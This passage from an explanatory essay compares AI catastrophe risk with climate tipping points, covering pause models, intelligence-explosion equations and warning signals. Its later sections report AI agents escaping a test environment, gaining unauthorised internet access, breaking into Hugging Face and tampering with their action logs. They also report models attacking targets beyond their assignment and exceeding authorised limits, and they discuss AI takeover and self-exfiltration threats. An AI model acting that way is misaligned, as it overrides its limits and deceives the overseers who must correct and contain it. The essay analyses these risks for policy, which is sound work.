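[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves every hazard from then on, for the current model and all stronger ones. A company builds S by using computing power ("compute") for safety research. That compute is then unavailable for serving customers or making models more capable. Returns diminish, so using all of a company's compute for safety instead of the usual 5 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

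The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. Under a regime where outside assessors check safety, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this drop, a month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

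The 75 percent figure is a forecaster's judgement, not a measurement. Gan also cites much lower judgements, including the AI researchers' 5 to 10 percent and a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100. The 8.3 percent figure is no firmer, because Gan derives it from two judgements and an assumption about what the safety regime amounts to. The scenario helps show how the parts of the problem fit together, but it should not be cited as an estimate of the risk.

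Gan asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to let no stage of development come more than twelve months late. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap of around 1 percent a month for each company. Gan uses 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. The limit on delay is twelve months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's companies stopped. It applies to every stage because a rival could overtake at any of them.

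Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far takes 5.8 halvings. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the minimum is 17.2 months. The government has 30 months in all, the 18 of full-speed development plus the 12 of permitted delay. Both promises are possible if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is half as productive, the minimum rises to over 34 months and no policy can keep both. The break-even point is 57 percent of the assumed productivity. (Gan gets the same 57 percent if the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.)

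This is only a minimum, because a company that only does safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which the company puts all its compute into safety for twelve months, then follows the original development path a year late. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so development that would have taken half of all compute takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, and at the assumed productivity it is 2 percent.

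Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. That figure looks small only because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent.

Research done early must also remain useful for much stronger models. If half of it becomes obsolete by the end of the period, the policy needs safety research to be 7 percent more productive than the scenario assumes. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a twelve-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes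 a model in which a later pause can be more valuable for the same reason. But waiting too long is risky, because three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months.

### When slowing down adds danger

The calculations above assume that safety research works. Gan also tests cases where it works less well, adjusting the underlying danger so that developing at full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. The first three rules below each delay development by a year.

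| Chance of catastrophe if safety research is | As productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One-year pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 16% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| AI research limited to models 21 months old | 68% | 81% | 87% | 92% |
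| Ceiling of 4.9% a month | 65% | 82% | 95% | development never finishes |

If safety research is useless, minimum compute shares raise the risk because they lengthen development from 18 months to 30, so the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan proves that any constant limit on research compute raises the risk when safety research produces nothing or very little. Restricting companies to old models for their AI research is worse, because it slows them most near the end, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

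The monthly ceiling on risk has a similar weakness. A company that reaches it has to slow down until it has learned enough to continue. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, that delays development by 52 months, and a moderate hazard over so many months makes catastrophe nearly certain. Even over 30 months, a hazard of 4.9 percent a month adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The comparison with full speed changes if the underlying danger stays fixed instead. With safety research half as productive as assumed, the ceiling then lowers the risk from 94 percent to 88 percent, although it still delays development by almost three years. In both versions, a monthly limit is a poor substitute for a limit on total risk.

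Even with the assumed productivity, the risk under the ceiling is still 65 percent after a year's delay. With a year of safety research at the start, followed by the original path, the risk under the same ceiling is 2 percent. Most of the difference comes from when the research happens and how much compute goes into it. A company slowed down at the last minute has little time to produce knowledge that reduces the risk.

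In the table, a pause lowers the risk to 70 percent even when safety research is useless. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards spends less time in the most dangerous stages. This only works if the pause starts early, since a year's pause beginning in month 15 raises the risk by almost 8 points. It also requires that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast the company takes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that hazard may rise more than in proportion to speed, in which case catching up quickly could add danger. The AI Futures Project also worries that companies might use a stockpile of idle chips to advance very rapidly once an agreement to pause ends.

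### What delay costs

One argument for speed is that people lose benefits by waiting. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, as Jones assumed, a one-year delay would leave people about 7 percent poorer at every later date. But with a curvature η of 2 or more, that loss would matter little to people who had become much richer.

A more serious drawback of waiting is the loss of lives. Bostrom's 2026 paper concentrates on people alive now, many of whom will die before AI can help them if its development takes longer. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, as Jones also assumed in one of his cases, each month of delay would lead to about 2.5 million more deaths.

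The benefit of a pause depends on Gan's numbers. In the scenario, a month's pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. If losing control meant that everyone died, that would save about 240 million lives on average. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent, the same month saves about 30 million, still far more than the delay loses. The pause stops saving lives on balance when safety research is only about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. At a hundredth, lives are lost both to the delay and to a higher risk of catastrophe, because the extra month with existing models adds more danger than the research removes.

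This calculation treats a death from old age and a death from AI as equally bad. Younger people have more years to lose in a catastrophe, and older people are less likely to live to see the benefits of delayed AI, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about a pause. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly, since a delay only postpones their benefits.

Another argument is that moving faster is safer. Acemoglu and Lensman describe an earlier model by Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises as people get richer, then falls once society moves enough research into protection. If AI risk follows this curve, faster growth shortens the time spent near the peak. The argument is strongest when most of the danger is state hazard and protection comes from wealth. It is weak if most of the danger comes from the steps in technology, or if safety research needs calendar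 time that money can't replace.

A rival can remove the benefit of delay. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months. If the leader pauses for longer than the rival needs to catch up, and the rival is no more careful, the rival will take the same dangerous steps and the leader will have lost its head start. Gan's model represents the rival only by the twelve-month limit, so it can't show how a rival would respond to a pause. If the rival joined the pause, that limit would not apply and safety research would have more time.

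The main difference between the economic models is what people do with extra time, more than how much that time is worth. Time helps if it brings evidence that doesn't depend on building the dangerous system, or if it produces protection faster than existing AI models add risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's AI models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That is a reason to expect more from a pause now than from the one proposed in 2023, but it is also an argument for having built those models first.

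## Does AI development have a tipping point?

How much a pause achieves depends on how fast AI would improve without one. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, because it could then design better ones. Economists have since modeled this feedback loop with a growth equation in which an explosion occurs only if one parameter is large enough.

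*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code. Each round of improvement has to add to the organisation's ability to make the next one. A rising share of AI-written code doesn't prove that this is happening.

### When progress speeds itself up

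Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. Leaving out a constant, its growth rate is

g = E^λ × A^(−β),

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This λ has nothing to do with the hazard rate.) While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. If they stop hiring, each improvement makes the next one harder and growth slows.

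If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

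The table shows how r affects progress if β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Months to double software quality nine times (a 512-fold gain) | Growth rate by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 | 0.3 times |
| 1.0 | 41 | the same |
| 1.2 | 25 | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 | 17 | 12 times |
| 1.9 | 10 | 270 times |

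Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that r is probably above 1. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used past progress in three areas of AI research to estimate r and found central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging over the three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

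They also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and an AI model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ a few thousand. The estimate assumes that AI researchers as good as top human ones would need no more computing power than today's models.

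### How good are the estimates of r?

The data are consistent with r being below 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r is clearly above 1 in only one of the three areas. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. In that case, r would be lower if only software improved. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, so r could be higher.

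The estimate of a year and a half is even less certain than r, because it depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If software efficiency also starts out tripling each year (another widely used estimate) instead of doubling every 4.5 months, the speed-up takes a little over three years. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but governments would have about twice as long to react.

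The equation must also fail at some point, because with Chan and colleagues' numbers each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by about month 19. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. People or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that AI capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

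An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then, running on the faster machines, double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times faster after four years, and their speed then grows 16-fold each year.

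Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Developers may avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly, but each round of improvement will still take some time. Ord concludes that growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ruling out infinite growth is little comfort to anyone worried about losing control of AI, since a few hundredfold improvement within two years might be enough for that to happen.

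### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Chan and colleagues' r applies when AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can sustain itself now, when AI does part of the work. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

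Their test multiplies how much extra research effort raises efficiency, how much extra efficiency raises capability, and how much extra capability raises research effort. The product has to exceed 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They assume that tripling research effort triples efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Those 7 points must then roughly triple research effort again, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

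The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for programmers were still unclear. Since then, Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

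This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, as one estimate that covers more than a model's main training suggests, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. If the gain in productivity is twofold, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, the figure per point falls to about 4 percent. That figure is also an average, and recent models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did. METR (2026), a note by two of the co-authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

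Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work and accept its conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chan and colleagues expect AI to reach the threshold soon, while Cunningham and colleagues stress how many things could keep AI below it.

One of them is computing power for experiments. Researchers can't tell whether a new training method works without trying it, and in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research went to work other than final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but the results were inconclusive. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software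 alone can't produce an explosion. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs effectively bigger, so researchers can't run more useful experiments than before. If small experiments can predict what happens at large scale, computing power limits progress much less.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would stop there until someone improved the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also expect AI to improve faster at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, than at tasks where success is hard to judge.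 AI could then become superhuman at optimising AI software without becoming much better at anything else.

Better chips would ease the limit on computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software alone from loops that also include chip design and production. A wider loop has fewer bottlenecks, but it is easier to stop and slower, because factories take years to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

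### What the developers report

The most striking evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In September it reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

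Outsiders can't check most of these figures, and Lermen (2026) warns against taking commercial labs' public statements out of context. A company raising money has reasons to look close to a breakthrough. The figures also measure activity better than progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, but they estimated their productivity gain at half that, and nobody knows how much the extra code or productivity improved the models.

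In Anthropic's tests, Claude models chose the next step in a research project better than human researchers did 50 percent of the time in 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. These results are good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, but much weaker evidence that the loop is about to sustain itself.

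Forecasts differ too. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a chance of at least 60 percent that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines better software with more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Even if Clark is right about automation, an explosion might not follow, because r could still be below 1 when AI does all the research.

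### Comparison with an ice sheet

AI development could have something like a climate tipping point. As models improve, they do more of the AI research, so there may be a level of capability at which progress becomes self-sustaining. Nobody knows where that level is, as with most climate thresholds, and a company could pass it without noticing at first.

In the climate equation, r corresponds to the strength of the feedback minus whatever damps it. If r were below 1, AI development would resemble Arctic summer sea ice, which has a feedback but no tipping point. AI would help to improve AI, but progress would still depend on people adding researchers and chips.

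The growth equation, however, has no hysteresis like that of an ice sheet. If a company shut down its AI researchers, E would fall back to the number of people on its staff, and progress would immediately become much slower than it was before the company used AI researchers. If AI had already raised software quality a hundredfold and β is about 1, the original staff would improve it at about 1 percent of their old pace, because AI would already have found the easier ideas. The better software would still exist, but nobody would have to run it. An intelligence explosion is therefore reversible as long as people are able and willing to switch the AI off.

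### Where irreversibility would come from

Loss of control is the most direct way for that to end. Chan and colleagues worry that AI systems with goals of their own could secretly corrupt the models they help to build, or copy themselves to computers outside the company and keep running there. Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is strong evidence that AI agents can escape the environment meant to contain them, but it doesn't show that these agents could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down, which a permanent loss of control requires.

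Human decisions can also be impossible to reverse. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. If a company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, nobody can recall every copy. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models with public weights are only about four months behind the best private ones. Releasing a model therefore resembles emitting a gas that stays in the air for centuries, although an old model matters less once better ones exist. The spread of models may also prevent a different permanent harm, since a company or government that alone had the strongest AI might become too powerful for anyone to challenge. Chan and colleagues note that wider access could help preserve checks on power.

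Dependence would take longer to develop. People who stop doing AI research lose the expertise they would need to find and fix problems in it, and the same could happen in hospitals, armies or public administration. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes this as the chance that a sector cannot return to the old technology. Of the possible sources of irreversibility, dependence is the most like an ice sheet. If two countries used equally capable AI, one that had kept its skills could give it up, while one that had lost them could not. The loss is probably not strictly permanent, since people can relearn skills, but that might take a generation.

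None of this requires r to be above 1. Thieves can steal weights and people can forget how to do their jobs even if AI improves at a steady pace. A self-sustaining acceleration leaves less time to prevent all of it. At ten times today's pace, a three-month safety test would span what is now two and a half years of progress. Protection is also often slower than the threat. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

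### Sudden takeover or gradual takeoff

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how it would happen, and their accounts resemble different climate models. In the best-known account, AI improves so quickly that one system overpowers humanity before anyone can respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI improving itself should either stall or explode, because a smooth rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This amounts to claiming that r is unlikely to be exactly 1, but progress would also look fairly smooth if r were close to 1. At 1.2, the pace of progress only roughly triples in two years, which is fast but might leave time to react.

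Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system, which is the growth equation in words. He thought that a project that got far enough ahead could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Among the climate models, Lemoine and Traeger's step hazard is closest to this scenario, except that a takeover could reduce the value of the future to zero, as in Cropper's model. For the takeover to be sudden, r must be well above 1 and the gains must extend from AI software to power over the physical world. Chan and colleagues doubt that the second condition would always hold, because experiments and supply chains take time however clever the planner is.

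The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely decent at it, so the acceleration should be spread over several generations of models. The developers' figures fit this view so far, since AI already does part of the research but cannot yet do all of it. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast, with world output doubling within some four-year period (about 19 percent growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

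A gradual takeoff could still end in catastrophe if society can't adapt quickly enough. The closest climate analogy is rate-induced tipping, in which a system tips because conditions change too fast, as may happen in permafrost. Every level of AI capability might be safe if it were reached slowly enough for people to adapt. In that case, capping the pace of progress would protect people better than banning a particular level of capability.

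### Catastrophe without an explosion

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, contrasts decisive risks such as a takeover with accumulative ones. In her 2024 account, smaller harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses, gradually weaken political and economic institutions. Society might survive each of these harms, but eventually a shock that a healthy society would have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. This matches the climate model in which random shocks tip a system that is already close to its threshold. The collapse would be sudden, but its causes would build up over years, and it would not require AI research to speed up.

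*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any sudden event. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do those jobs, institutions have less reason to listen. People then have less influence to resist being replaced further, so the process reinforces itself. The closest climate counterpart is a large ice sheet, which may be committed to collapse long before most of the ice has gone. The argument is weaker for democracies, where people could vote to limit AI while their votes still counted, and no one has measured how quickly people would lose political influence as they became less economically useful.

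In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is not exceptional. They compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace, and people to keep control through ordinary measures such as audits and monitoring. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar disagreement about AI research itself, where some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop and others see tools comparable to spreadsheets. On the normal-technology view, harm grows with use and has no tipping point, like the smooth damage curve in DICE.

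Economic data so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But adoption by ordinary firms is weak evidence about progress inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it. AI software could therefore improve explosively while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Evidence that r is below 1 would count against a sudden takeover, but it would not rule out the slower catastrophes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe, which depend on how people come to rely on AI.

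## Would either catastrophe give warning?

People can prevent a catastrophe, sudden or slow, only if they notice it coming, and an ice sheet or an AI company could pass a threshold without anyone realising. Climate scientists have a candidate method for detecting thresholds in advance, based on the mathematics of tipping. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, and people rely instead on tests, limits that developers set for themselves, and accidents.

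### Slowing down near a threshold

In the tipping equation used earlier, dx/dt = a + x − x³, a small nudge away from the stable state dies away at the rate α = 3x² − 1. As the driver a rises towards its critical value of 0.385, α falls to zero, so the system takes longer to recover. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

Nobody can nudge an ocean current to see how fast it recovers, but weather nudges it all the time. Close to the stable state μ, the equation with random disturbances added is approximately

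dx = −α(x − μ) dt + σ dB,

where dB is random noise and σ is its strength. The first term pulls the system back. The variance of x, which measures the size of its fluctuations, is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two readings taken a time Δt apart is e^(−αΔt). When α is small, each disturbance has barely faded before the next one arrives. The fluctuations therefore grow, and each reading looks more like the one before it.

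| Driver a | Recovery rate α | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Variance, compared with a = 0 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the rise in variance comes close to the threshold. When the driver has covered 78 percent of the distance, the variance has only a little more than doubled, and a short or noisy record could easily hide that increase.

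### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used the method to estimate when the AMOC, the Atlantic current system, will collapse. Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the study used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, subtracting twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and correlation in this record have both been above their natural range since about 1970.

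Near a threshold of this kind, α² is proportional to the driver's remaining distance to the threshold. If the driver advances steadily, α² falls in a straight line, and the forecast is the date when the line reaches zero. One version of the calculation gave 2057. Another, which fitted the whole equation to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95 percent interval of 2037 to 2109. The interval first published was 2025 to 2095, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, reported a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years.

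The forecast depends heavily on choices that the data don't settle. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that subtracting the global average once, as earlier researchers had done, moves the date to 2123. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, tested the method in several other ways. The original equation always contains a tipping point, so fitting it to data can only estimate when a collapse will come, not whether it will. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a slightly more general equation that allows for a tipping point but doesn't require one. The new equation fitted the record at least as well and projected a smooth weakening with no collapse. When they applied the original method to 1,000 artificial records generated with the new equation, it predicted collapses around the middle of this century, although none of the records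 was heading for one.

They also objected to the interval. The original calculation penalises certain values of one parameter, and without that penalty the interval runs from 2042 to 2834. The temperature record is also a problem, because ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century and the procedure that fills the gaps pulls values towards the average. This makes early fluctuations look too small, so the variance in the record rises even if the ocean hasn't changed.

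An earlier study by Ben-Yami and Boers (2024) reached the same conclusion. It found tipping dates from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data set and the temperatures used as a stand-in, according to TerraDaily. Boers and Ben-Yami worked on both critiques, so they aren't independent, but the test with artificial records is convincing by itself because it shows that the method can give a confident date when no collapse is coming. It doesn't show that the AMOC is safe, and Morr and colleagues don't claim that it does. A range of six thousand years is useless for planning, and laboratory experiments on cooperation suggest that groups rarely avoid a threshold when they are this unsure where it is.

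### Tests on a simulated collapse

Nobody has observed an AMOC collapse, so the best test of any warning signal is a collapse inside a climate model. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water very slowly to the North Atlantic of a detailed climate model for more than 1,700 simulated years. The current then fell from about 10 million to 2 million cubic metres of water a second within a century, and parts of north-western Europe cooled by more than 1°C a decade. The classic warning signals are rises in variance and correlation, but both fell over the whole approach to the collapse.

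Van Westen and colleagues proposed a different signal, based on the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In their simulation, this quantity reached its lowest point about 25 years before the collapse, with a range of 9 to 41 years. In the real ocean it has been falling for forty years, the direction that leads towards tipping, but the records are too short to show how far away the lowest point is. The simulated collapse also required about 80 times as much fresh water as Greenland's ice now releases, which they attribute to known biases in the model.

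Researchers have since looked for earlier signals. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, applied a method that tracks the slowest changes in the current's structure to the same collapse, and it gave a warning 77 years ahead. In further simulations, the method gave warning of all four collapses caused by steady forcing but none of the three rapid ones caused by random fluctuations, for which only a single measure of the current's strength was available. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that in a high-resolution ocean model the Gulf Stream jumps 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapses. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north since 1993, but so far it has not jumped.

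Twenty-five years' notice, or even 77, would not be much time to rebuild the world's energy system. Getting a longer warning would take more years of data. In a simulation in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), the classic signals appeared up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

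The theory also assumes slow change. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) shows with the standard equation that if the driver moves quickly, the system lags behind, and its fluctuations may grow only after the threshold has passed. A late warning could still be useful, because a slow system leaves some time to turn back. But even a correct warning would not show how large the coming change will be, since slowing down looks much the same before a small change as before a large one. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) found mixed signals in a model where the current can shut down one region at a time. To learn which change is coming, scientists need a realistic model of the whole system, which the early-warning method had seemed to make unnecessary.

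### What the planet's past adds

Climate scientists can at least check that tipping happens. During the last ice age, the North Atlantic climate repeatedly jumped between cold and mild states. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) describes Northern Hemisphere swings of 10 to 15°C within a decade, though ice cores show changes that large in Greenland, and the hemisphere's average change was smaller. Records of such jumps go back hundreds of thousands of years.

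Some past transitions also gave a warning. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues looked for slowing down before eight ancient climate shifts. One was the end of the "greenhouse" Earth 34 million years ago, when the planet went from tropical to icy. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) calls the prediction for that case excellent. In East Africa, wet periods ended with flickering, in which a system briefly enters its new state before moving there for good. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports extreme episodes lasting 20 to 80 years, which began more than a thousand years before the final change.

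This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers chose these cases because a transition followed, so the cases can't show how often fluctuations grow without one. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, a study of shells, found two periods of instability in the region, and the AMOC did not collapse after the first. Ancient climates also changed mostly under slow natural pressures, whereas people are warming the planet fast. Lohmann calls human-caused tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem because nobody can test a forecasting method on earlier events of the same kind.

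### What plays this part for AI

Researchers have no record of past AI transitions, and no accepted equation for loss of control from which to derive a warning signal. They can, however, run the same AI system thousands of times and measure how often it behaves dangerously, which oceanographers will never be able to do with the AMOC. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

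Capability tests have a problem like that of the short ocean record. METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and in May 2026 it warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set contained too few long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached at least 16 hours, so the measurements were becoming unreliable for the models that mattered most.

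Developers use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level and a more dangerous "Critical" level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model seven months later, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model anyway but gave only a small group access to the strongest cyber abilities. Unlike a climate threshold, a developer's threshold is a line in a policy that the company can move. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

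Accidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, are the other source of warning. METR investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

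OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August. On 20 September an agent in another training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have that access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and other work involving tools for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had given up plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

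The shelving is the best example so far of a warning that worked, since the problem came to light before the public had the model. But it addresses only part of the danger, because OpenAI had already taken the step hazard of training the model, and any risk from running it internally depends on how the company uses it.

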